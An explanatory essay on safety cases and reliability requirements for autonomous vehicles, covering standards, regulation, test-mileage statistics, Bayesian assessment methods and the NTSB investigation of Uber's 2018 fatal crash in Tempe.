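# Safety Cases and Reliability Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles, and Their Effect on AI Development

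## What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Developers of autonomous vehicles write safety cases to show that a car or truck can drive itself on particular roads without exposing passengers and other road users to more risk than society will accept. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that international rules already require such an argument for type approval of automated vehicles. Several industry standards build on the same idea.

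Self-driving vehicles need a safety argument because they have no human driver. For an ordinary car, the authorities check the vehicle against technical standards and license the driver separately. A medical check, a written test and a road test don't guarantee good driving, but they give the state some reason to trust the driver, who is then responsible for the consequences. According to the International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), which is based on an expert roundtable the intergovernmental body held in January 2023, neither the vehicle checks nor the driver licensing suits a vehicle that drives itself. A test track can show whether a brake works but can't reproduce every traffic situation, so the developer has to argue from a limited set of tests to a conclusion about all future driving.

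Modern driving systems learn much of their behaviour from data, which makes that step harder. It also leads people in the field to disagree about whether requiring a safety case changes how engineers design and train these systems, and whether it speeds up or delays the arrival of safe vehicles on the road.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

Definitions of a safety case vary in wording, but *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) identifies a common requirement that a structured argument, supported by evidence, establish safety in a given context. The writer starts with a broad claim and uses an explicit strategy to split it into narrower claims, continuing until each of the narrowest is supported by evidence. Engineers often draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a graphical language for such arguments.

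A simple safety case, invented for illustration, might claim that a vehicle yields to pedestrians at crossings in one city district. The context is the district's map, a top speed of 40 km/h and dry roads. The strategy might follow the order of the driving task: the vehicle detects a person near a crossing, predicts whether that person will step out, plans a stop, and brakes. Each step becomes a claim that needs its own evidence. At 40 km/h the vehicle covers 11.1 metres a second. If the software takes half a second to react and the brakes then slow the vehicle at 6 m/s², it travels 5.6 metres before braking starts and v²/2a = 11.1²/(2 × 6) = 10.3 metres afterwards, about 16 metres in all. The vehicle therefore has to detect pedestrians from 16 metres away, plus some margin. The developer can test this on recordings not used to train the network, in simulation, and on a track with dummies.

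A safety case needs an argument for why the test reports are evidence that the vehicle is safe. The developer has to explain why these recordings represent the district's crossings, and why simulated pedestrians behave enough like real ones for the simulation results to be valid.

Safety engineers use the word "defeater" for anything that would weaken or invalidate a claim. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) approvingly cites the view that deliberately searching for defeaters helps counteract confirmation bias. Rain is a defeater here because if a wet road cuts the deceleration to 4 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 21 metres, and evidence gathered at 16 metres no longer supports the claim. Poorer detection of children is another defeater. Li and colleagues (2024), whose work the International Transport Forum reports, compared eight pedestrian detectors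 and found that the proportion of children they missed was on average 20% higher than the proportion of adults. A high detection rate for pedestrians overall could hide this difference. The developer can answer a defeater with more evidence, a change to the vehicle (such as a lower speed near schools) or a narrower claim (such as one that excludes rain). Any doubt that remains is residual risk, which the safety case should state.

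Some safety cases rely on arguments other than the one from tests. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists several, including comparison, conformity with a norm and formal estimates of risk. A vehicle's safety case will usually combine different kinds. They differ in strength. Conformity, for example, shows only that the developer followed a standard, which supports a claim of safety only as far as the standard fits the hazard.

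### Who drives, and where

A driver assistance system steers and brakes while a human supervises and remains responsible. An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task without human supervision while it is engaged. SAE International, an engineering body, classifies driver assistance as level 2 or below and an ADS as level 3 or above. At level 3, the person in the driver's seat does not have to watch the road but must take over on request. At level 4, the system operates within its limits without needing a human to take over.

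The distinction determines what a safety case can rely on. A case for driver assistance can rely on the human to catch errors, but this is weak support. Participants at the International Transport Forum's roundtable pointed to frequent crashes and near misses from late reactions even at level 2. One proposal at the roundtable was for the law to skip level 3, because a person who has stopped paying attention is unlikely to judge a hard situation better than the system that has just failed to handle it. Existing law, however, provides for the approval of level 3 systems under United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping.

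An ADS also has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. The safety case covers only that domain. Narrowing the domain is often the easiest way to simplify the case, since a robotaxi that stays in a dry, well-mapped suburb needs evidence only about that suburb. But the developer has to revisit the argument each time it extends the domain, for example to a snowy city or a motorway.

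The fallback is what the system does when it leaves its domain or fails within it, typically slowing down, switching on the hazard lights and stopping in a safe place. Some faults don't require a stop. If a long-range sensor fails, for example, the vehicle might continue at a lower top speed, and its safety case would then have to show that this speed is low enough to be safe.

### The main standards

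ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a camera losing power as someone steps onto a crossing. ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur without a fault, because the specification is incomplete or because the sensors and software work as built but fall short. An example is a detector that mistakes a person under an umbrella for a road sign. UL 4600 is a standard for evaluating autonomous products using a goal-based safety case. ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), gives guidance on achieving and demonstrating the safety of level 3 and level 4 systems from design through post-deployment. ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

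This guidance is still changing. ISO published TS 5083 in April 2025, exempting every system already in operation or under development at the time, and marked it for revision that December. In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, a survey of research, standards and law, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) listed 102 standards then in preparation, including ISO/PAS 8800. They agree with earlier critics that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 adequately addresses the hazards specific to systems that learn from data.

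Legislators have confused faults with shortfalls. Germany's implementing regulation for automated vehicles requires a vehicle at an intersection to stay more than three seconds away from any collision. A manufacturer who departs from this must carry out a state-of-the-art safety evaluation, and the regulation presumes that ISO 26262 supplies one. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, object that too small a gap is a misjudgement by working software, which ISO 21448 covers. On a literal reading, a developer could satisfy ISO 26262 without ever examining that hazard.

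### Legal routes to the road

Under type approval, an authority must assess and approve a type of vehicle before it can be sold. The European Union uses this system and largely adopts United Nations regulations. It applies UN Regulation No. 157 to level 3 systems and its own Regulation 2022/1426 to level 4 systems. New United Nations rules for driverless vehicles followed in 2026. Both earlier regulations require the manufacturer to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that type approval has a reputation for slowing innovation. Legislators must write the rules before the technology can enter the market, and they need enough expertise to avoid setting infeasible requirements.

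The United States relies on self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that a vehicle complies with federal standards and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls. Axios' *How safe is safe enough?* (April 2025) reports that, without federal rules on autonomy, companies decided for themselves when an ADS was safe enough. It says that some of the voluntary safety assessments NHTSA encourages them to file read like marketing brochures. Gatik, a freight company, hired an outside auditor to check parts of its safety case, which suggests that at least one firm saw some value in providing evidence that wasn't required.

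An operating permit allows a specific use in a specific place. German law lets the authorities approve level 4 vehicles for defined operating areas on German roads, but this approval doesn't apply across the EU as a type approval does. American states add their own rules to the federal ones, and these are strict in California and more permissive in Arizona and Texas, as The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes. A robotaxi company in California is therefore subject to both a federal agency that acts after the fact and a state that can suspend its service.

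### How safe is safe enough

Engineers define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Most rules on automated driving require the absence of unreasonable risk, which allows some risk but sets no numerical limit. United Nations Regulation No. 157 and the EU regulation treat a risk as unreasonable if it exceeds that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. Nolte and colleagues point out that neither regulation defines risk itself, so it is unclear whether broken traffic rules or blocked traffic count as harm.

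A positive risk balance means that automated driving causes less harm overall than human driving does. This is hard to apply because the result depends on which human drivers are the baseline. The International Transport Forum cites one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom, so a system that halved the American rate would still do worse than British drivers. The human figures also include old cars, drunk drivers and bad weather, while robotaxis are new and drive only on chosen streets. A positive balance can also hide a shift of harm from one group to another. If automation saved reckless young men but killed more children, the balance could be positive and the public would still be right to reject it. A European Commission expert group proposed in 2020 that no category of road user should end up at greater risk than before.

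Requiring parity with a defined human driver avoids some of this. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", which excludes drunk and distracted drivers from the baseline and so sets a higher standard than the average driver. However, crash statistics do not separate careful drivers from careless ones, so someone has to model the careful driver using assumed reaction times and habits, and the standard then depends on those assumptions.

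Germany's implementing regulation mixes different safety criteria. One clause requires a permit to be withdrawn if hazards to life and limb "cannot be ruled out", but no moving vehicle can meet that condition. Another clause allows the level of risk typical of local traffic, and a third calls for tests to show that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. Nolte and colleagues warn that only the courts may be able to settle what the regulation requires, and that developers meanwhile carry the legal risk of every compromise between caution and mobility. They found the British act the most consistent of the texts they compared, although it still lacked implementing rules in early 2025.

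The choice of criterion affects a developer's work. Demonstrating a positive risk balance requires a great many miles of driving, whereas a team can test whether a vehicle performs as well as a defined driver one scenario at a time.

### How requirements reach AI development

A requirement can affect what the engineers who build a driving system measure, which architectures they can justify, what data they collect, when they may release the system, and what they must correct afterwards. The International Transport Forum and Ullrich and colleagues describe mechanisms for all of these effects. Neither followed a developer before and after a rule took effect, so their accounts make the influence plausible but don't show how large it is.

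Measurement comes first because teams optimise for what the authority tests. The International Transport Forum warns that a manufacturer that knows the test scenarios in advance can tune the vehicle to them and make it less safe in other situations. The Forum recommends random, constantly renewed scenarios. Safety Pool, a British database of 250,000 scenarios, gives companies credits for the scenarios they contribute, which they can use to access the rest.

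Experts disagree about architecture. A safety case needs reasons that people can follow, and a large neural network offers few. The International Transport Forum therefore wants governments to steer industry towards models that are explainable from the outset. The Forum writes that better-performing algorithms tend to be less explainable, but it also reports the roundtable's view that accuracy and explainability need not conflict. Ullrich and colleagues see promise in end-to-end models, which turn sensor data into driving actions or a planned path with few hand-written steps, and especially in modular versions of them. They argue that better performance contributes directly to safety, and they want assurance methods that work for any architecture. A regulator who took the Forum's advice might push a developer of end-to-end models to redesign them, while one who followed Ullrich and colleagues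 would ask the developer for more test data.

Data matter to both camps. A learned system gets its assumptions about the world from its training data, so its safety case must justify those data. The roundtable discussed a company that tests mostly in a neighbourhood where testing is cheap and then deploys somewhere quite different. If such a company had to show that its data match the operational design domain, it would send its cars to different places. If it also had to record where the data came from, an auditor could check the match. Ullrich and colleagues also propose software that detects, while the car is driving, when incoming data no longer resemble the training data.

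A safety case affects development most at release, at least if the developer makes completing it a condition of release. Aurora, an American trucking company, said that it would not launch driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston until it had completed its case, and reported the case 99% complete at the end of January 2025. That figure measures progress through Aurora's own argument, not how safe the trucks are. Learning systems complicate this condition. Ullrich and colleagues argue that fine-tuning (further training of an existing network for a particular task) invalidates earlier proofs of the network's safety because it changes the network's internal weights. If every retrained model needs fresh proof, each release takes more work, and a team may well choose to release less often.

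Ullrich and colleagues worry that strict rules may limit the use of the technology and that binding ones could amount to "indirect control" of research, so they favour open standards without legal force. Their survey includes no measured case of a rule diverting research. Voluntary standards also have a known drawback. Under the American arrangement that Axios describes, a company may publish a brochure instead of following good guidance.

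Safety also depends on corrections after release. The International Transport Forum would require developers to report crashes and, during testing, disengagements (switches from automated to manual driving), together with the distances driven. It cites aviation as a model, because investigators there turn each failure into changes for the whole system. It also suggests recertification once hardware or software has changed beyond some threshold. Ullrich and colleagues reject letting each car keep learning on the road, because its safety would then depend on how its owner used it. They prefer periodic retraining away from the road and renewed checks for the entire fleet, similar to Germany's regular vehicle inspections. The threshold for a new check is hard to set, because a recheck that stops a bad update also delays a good one. While the fleet waits, it either stands still or keeps driving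 with a defect that its maker already knows how to fix.

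## How many test miles a reliability claim needs

The most direct way to show that a car drives safely is to drive it and count the crashes. Google's self-driving cars covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015 and had 11 crashes, none fatal. The company presented its test mileage to Congress as evidence of safety. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, found that supporting a claim about deaths or injuries would take from millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on the claim.

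### Driving without a death

The simplest test requires a fleet to drive a set distance without killing anyone. Suppose a car has the same small probability R of a fatal failure in every mile, and that one mile has no bearing on the next. Its chance of driving one mile without a fatal failure is 1 − R, and its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − R)ⁿ. The tester wants n to be so large that a car with a rate of R or worse would probably have failed by then. For a confidence level C, such a car may have a chance of at most 1 − C of getting through, so (1 − R)ⁿ = 1 − C. Taking logarithms gives n = ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − R). When R is tiny, ln(1 − R) is almost exactly −R, and the formula becomes

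n = −ln(1 − C)/R

In 2013 American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so R = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) = 2.996, and dividing by R gives n = 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year and need about 12.5 years to reach that distance. As a rule of thumb, the distance needed is three divided by the rate. By this rule, Google's 1.3 million miles show only that the fatality rate was probably below 230 per 100 million miles, about 210 times the human rate.

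The required distance depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which would cut the distance to 64 million miles, while 99% would raise it to 422 million.

Passing the test at 95% confidence means that a car more dangerous than human drivers would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that the car is 95% likely to be as safe as a human driver. Cars safer than human drivers can also fail the test. A car twice as safe has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and one ten times as safe still fails about a quarter of the time. Kalra and Paddock therefore treat 275 million miles as a lower bound.

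### Estimating a rate and proving an improvement

Once a fleet has had fatal crashes, the developer has to estimate the fatality rate from the number of deaths, which varies by chance. If the expected number of deaths over some distance is x, the actual number will typically differ from it by about √x, so the relative error is about 1/√x. To estimate the rate to within 20% at 95% confidence, the developer needs x to be about 96, since 1.96/√96 ≈ 0.2. At the human fatality rate, that many deaths would be expected over 8.8 billion miles, which the hundred cars would take 400 years to drive.

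Proving that the cars are safer than human drivers is also slow when the difference is modest. Suppose their true rate is 20% below the human one, at 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. Over 5 billion miles, about 54 people would die with human drivers and about 43 with the automated cars. This difference of 11 deaths is just enough to pass a one-sided test at 95% confidence, which requires 1.645 times the standard deviation of √43 = 6.6. But the fleet's actual count is about as likely to fall above 43 as below it, so a fleet that is truly 20% safer would pass only about half the time. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an 80% chance of passing would require 11 billion miles, or 518 years. The required distance grows roughly with the inverse square of the percentage improvement, and detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

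Deaths are the hardest case. Kalra and Paddock repeated all three calculations for injuries and crashes that Americans report:

| Claim about the automated fleet | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, shown by driving without an event, 95% confidence | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
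| Rate known to within 20%, 95% confidence | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one, 95% confidence and 80% chance of detection | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A test that passes a dangerous car exposes everyone on the road to it. Kalra and Paddock also consider it a serious mistake to fail a car that is safer than human drivers, because the delay leaves people exposed to the risks of human driving for longer. They mention that a non-inferiority test may need fewer miles. Developers could use one if society agreed to accept cars that it expected to be safer than human drivers and that were at worst slightly more dangerous. Someone would first have to decide how many extra deaths would be acceptable.

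### A moving benchmark and more frequent crashes

The human death rate in the formula keeps changing, and the lower it is, the more miles a developer needs to show that a machine matches human drivers. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, the latest full year, which yields 272 million miles. NHTSA's November 2026 press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, gives 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which yields 294 million. Part of that difference is seasonal, since the rate for the first half of 2025 was also below the full-year figure. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the non-profit National Safety Council, gives 1.12 for the same six months of 2026, which lowers the distance to 267 million miles. In 1994, when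 the rate was 1.73, a developer could have made the same claim with 173 million.

Developers can avoid most of this mileage by counting a more common event. If human drivers have a type of crash once per million miles, then R = 10⁻⁶ and the formula gives 3 million event-free miles, which the hundred cars would cover in 50 days. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had logged 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. That is enough for many claims about injuries and crashes, but even with no deaths, it would fall short of RAND's minimum for a claim about deaths.

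However, common events are weaker evidence about serious crashes. A car that brakes early may avoid most minor bumps and still fail to recognise an overturned lorry on a motorway. In a 2016 comparison cited by Kalra and Paddock, Blanco and colleagues found that Google's fleet might have fewer crashes with only property damage than human drivers do, but they could draw no conclusion about injuries or deaths.

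The human rate is also less certain for minor crashes, because many drivers never report them. Kalra and Paddock allow for a true rate of 382 crashes per 100 million miles instead of the reported 190. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers that recorded every crash would therefore appear to crash about twice as often as the reported human rate. Kusano et al. (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles*, note that since 2021 NHTSA has required developers to report crashes under a different standard from the one used for police databases. Companies must report those crashes but not the miles they drive, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Outsiders therefore need the company to supply its mileage before they can calculate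 a crash rate.

### Evidence from before the road test

Before a developer starts counting miles on the road, it usually has simulation results for its car, and it may have verified some components by conventional methods. RAND's formula doesn't take this evidence into account. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) offers a way to include it, called conservative Bayesian inference.

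Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it as test results arrive. When the tests produce few or no deaths, the result depends heavily on the prior, and assessors often choose one for mathematical convenience. In the conservative method, the assessor states only a few beliefs that he or she can defend and, of all the priors consistent with them, uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

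In the paper's main example, the claim is that the car's fatality rate is no worse than the human rate, p. The assessor sets an engineering goal, ε, of one hundredth of p, or 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, and is 90% confident before any road testing that the car meets it. The assessor also accepts that no car can have a rate below 10⁻¹⁵, since tyres and engines sometimes fail however good the software is.

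If nobody dies in testing, the most pessimistic prior leaves two possibilities: a 90% chance that the car's rate is exactly ε, and a 10% chance that it is just above p. The odds in favour of the good car start at 9 to 1, and a final confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, so the road test has to multiply the odds by 19/9 = 2.11. Driving n miles without a death multiplies them by e^((p − ε)n). The distance is therefore

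n = ln(2.11)/(p − ε) = 0.747/(1.079 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles

which is a quarter of RAND's figure. The comparison is somewhat loose, because here 95% is the probability that the claim is true, while in RAND's calculation it describes how often the test would catch a bad car.

The saving depends on the starting belief. If the assessor is only 10% confident that the car meets its goal, the odds start at 1 to 9, the test has to multiply them by 171, and the distance rises to 476 million miles. By the same formula, the method needs fewer miles than RAND's only if the assessor starts with roughly even odds or better. An assessor who is already 95% confident needs no road test. Anyone who accepts the lower mileage therefore needs to examine closely how the 90% was chosen.

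Zhao and colleagues suggest that the starting confidence could come from the car's architecture. Engineers can't yet prove that a large learned driving model is correct, but they can pair it with a simpler safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. If that subsystem contains no machine learning, they can verify it by established methods. Evidence about the subsystem can reduce the road miles needed, which gives developers a reason to build a separately verifiable runtime monitor or fallback around a learned model. A developer with an end-to-end model and no such subsystem would find high starting confidence harder to justify. Even with one, Zhao and colleagues concede, supporting a strong enough prior belief remains an unsolved problem. No amount of fatality-free driving lets the assessor claim a rate below ε, because nothing in the stated beliefs supports one.

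A single death greatly increases the number of test miles needed. For a developer claiming a rate of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, starting from the same 90% confidence, the formula gives about 186 million miles if there are no deaths. With one death, the paper gives 3.88 billion, about 20 times as many. This is because the most pessimistic prior now puts the good car's death rate at the floor of 10⁻¹⁵, where a death is almost impossible, so a death is strong evidence that the car is not the good one. With 43 deaths and a claimed rate 20% below the human one, the conservative method needs 79 billion miles, whereas Bayesian inference from a uniform prior needs 6.4 billion. A follow-up, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), defends the difference as serving public safety, because the method keeps unnoticed optimism out of the prior. But the floor is itself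 an assumption, and in these examples a higher one would reduce the extra miles required.

### Updates, other roads and simulated miles

These calculations all assume that the car stays the same during testing. But developers retrain and patch their software throughout testing, and they would be negligent not to do so after a fatal crash. Zhao and colleagues point out that such a redesign could make the fatality data obsolete.

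Suppose the hundred cars receive new software every month and only miles with the current version count. Each version drives about 1.8 million miles. If no one dies in those miles, the formula gives an upper limit of 164 deaths per 100 million miles, 150 times the human rate, and the count restarts at zero with the next version. Counting every mile since the programme began is no better, because it credits the new software with earlier versions' record. Bayesian methods have the same weakness when the prior is based on an earlier system. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that even small changes in architecture or function can significantly change a system's behaviour and make earlier knowledge unrepresentative.

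One possible defence, which Zhao and colleagues accept only as a first approximation, is that a verified safety subsystem holds the car's overall reliability steady while the learned part changes. A car running an updated model gets into different situations, so the subsystem has to deal with failures that nobody tested it against.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to follow the effect of updates directly. They analysed 51 months of Waymo's test data from California, which contained 528 disengagements, using engineering models of how software improves as its faults are fixed. By the end, their best estimate was that the cars had an even chance of driving 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next disengagement. The models gave useful forecasts of these frequent events once the researchers had corrected them for past errors. But they can't establish that a car is safe, because the latest update may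 break the trend, and this wouldn't show in the data until the next failure. The researchers also warn against treating disengagements per mile as a measure of safety, since this gives developers a reason to improve the number instead of the car.

The number of test miles needed also depends on where the car is driven. NHTSA's estimates for 2025 range from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. At those rates, the formula gives 637 million miles for Rhode Island and 188 million for New Mexico. Rhode Island had only 37 deaths that year, so its rate is unstable, but larger states also differ widely. A developer that tested on quiet roads and compared its results with the national average would make its car look safer than it is, and the results would be weak evidence of safety on busier roads elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues assume in their examples that testing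 statistically matches later use, and leave tests that deliberately favour difficult conditions to future work.

Simulation offers far more miles than road testing, and more control over the conditions. Developers already need it, or something like it, to interpret their road tests, because a trained operator usually takes over before a crash and they then have to work out what the car would have done. But a billion simulated miles are weak evidence of safety if the simulator never generates the hazards that kill people, or if its camera images are easier to interpret than real ones. Engineers can check a simulator against common events such as hard braking. They turned to simulation because they had data on few fatal crashes, so they also have few real ones to check it against.

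### From counting miles to making an argument

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" and would have to supplement road tests with simulation, scenario tests, mathematical analysis and focused tests of hardware and software. A safety case explains how all this evidence fits together. It can support claims about common crashes with road mileage, claims about the fallback with verification, and claims about emergency braking with track tests. After an update, the developer can renew the evidence for only the claims the change affects, provided it can justify keeping the existing evidence for the others, which may be difficult with a retrained network.

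It is harder to establish how much these calculations influenced regulators. The UN and EU demand for documented freedom from unreasonable risk is at least consistent with them, since test mileage alone could not show before release that a fleet meets that standard for deaths. A safety case does not remove the need for the missing miles, however. It makes the claim depend on judgements about evidence, much as the Bayesian method makes it depend on the prior, and an assessor can get those judgements wrong.

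Kalra and Paddock expected uncertainty to remain even after developers had used every available method. They therefore recommended pilot schemes in which developers, insurers, government and consumers would share the liability. They also recommended rules that authorities would revise at scheduled safety reviews as they learned more. Industry wanted better measures too, and in the summer of 2017 Uber's self-driving unit asked RAND to help devise a framework for measuring the safety of automated vehicles.

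## The Uber crash in Tempe and the UL 4600 standard

In the autumn of 2017, soon after asking RAND for help measuring safety, Uber's self-driving unit cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

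### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with radar, cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and its own driving software. It was travelling at 44 mph on a dry road with street lighting. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. From there, gentle braking at v²/2d = 19.8²/(2 × 107) = 1.8 m/s² would have stopped the car in time. The software didn't brake for her because it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path.

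The software first classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted its path from the typical goal of such an object and from its tracking history, meaning its recorded positions. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along that lane. An object classified as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions and treated it as new.

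| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
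| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg's successive positions would have shown that she was moving sideways towards the car's lane, but the software lost them each time it reclassified her. It also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crosswalk. It could infer from a person's speed that they were crossing elsewhere, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

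At 1.5 seconds before impact the software planned to steer around Herzberg, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. Avoiding her by braking would have exceeded Uber's limits of 7 m/s² for deceleration and 5 m/s³ for jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up. In such cases the software suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. Uber had introduced this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. It could not, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

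The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the suppression's effect. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the suppression began. If the software had instead braked immediately within its own limits, and the brakes had responded without delay, the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph, because the jerk limit allowed the braking to build up only slowly. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. The suppression therefore mattered less than the preceding 4.4 seconds, when the software had detected her but didn't predict a collision.

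### Factory brakes and a human operator

The Volvo came with its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled both whenever its software was driving, because Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's and the brake module could not rank competing commands from the two systems.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British organisation, Thatcham Research, obtained a similar result on a test track. In its tests with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard XC90 either avoided the collision or slowed considerably before impact.

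The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash, and it named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

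It also held that Uber should have expected this failure. People are poor at monitoring automation, and they get worse as it fails less often, a tendency called automation complacency. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's occasional checks of in-car video had caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine, but the investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Meanwhile, Uber had removed the second crew member, who might have noticed the phone or the pedestrian, and made the remaining operator log unusual events as well.

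### What the investigators found and recommended

The NTSB traced Uber's failings to an inadequate safety culture. The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also filled the safety manager's role. The unit also lacked a safety management system, which consists of safety policies, a process for managing risks, continual checks that risk controls work, and training and communication across the organisation.

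Such a system might have exposed a contradiction in the test programme. Uber trained its operators to expect people to cross the road away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely saw this happen. But the software did not assign pedestrians outside crosswalks the goal of crossing the road. The operators were therefore the main protection against a known gap in the software, and Uber rarely checked whether they were watching the road.

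Public oversight was also weak. Arizona had allowed testing without an application since 2015. An executive order issued 17 days before the crash required a written statement only from companies testing with nobody in the vehicle, so Uber didn't have to submit one. At the federal level, NHTSA invited developers to describe their approach to 12 areas of safety in a self-assessment report, but it neither required these reports nor evaluated them. By late 2019, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California alone.

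The NTSB can recommend changes but can't impose them. It asked NHTSA to make the self-assessments mandatory and to judge whether each included adequate safeguards for testing. It asked Arizona to require developers to apply for a testing permit, explain in the application how they would manage crash risk and inattentive operators, and have experts review the application before the state granted the permit. It also wanted other states to hear about the crash and adopt the same process, and it asked Uber to finish building a safety management system. It accepted that performance standards for finished driving systems would be hard to write, and didn't ask for them. For testing, the NTSB came close to recommending a small safety case, because the developer would have to explain in advance why the test was safe enough and someone else would have to review the explanation.

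### What followed the crash

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It had cited technical obstacles as its reason for disabling Volvo's factory systems. By the time tests resumed, it had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on ranking the brake commands, so those systems could stay on.

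After the crash, Uber changed the driving software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and to predict that a pedestrian might cross the road at any point. Uber also removed the one-second suppression and allowed emergency braking even when it could only reduce the severity of an impact. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. The engineers knew this scenario in detail, so the result suggests that they had fixed this failure but is weak evidence that they had fixed others.

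Most of these changes concerned the rules around the classifier. The NTSB expected a developmental system to misclassify objects and wanted enough layers of protection to keep those errors from killing anyone. Uber therefore brought back the second crew member and installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also set up a separate safety department and planned to have a full safety management system by 2024.

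The unit also published a safety case framework. Its top claim was that the vehicles were acceptably safe to operate on public roads, and the claims below it fell under five headings: proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Uber agreed to sell the unit to the trucking company Aurora in December 2020, before the planned safety management system was due. Aurora organised its own framework under the same five headings.

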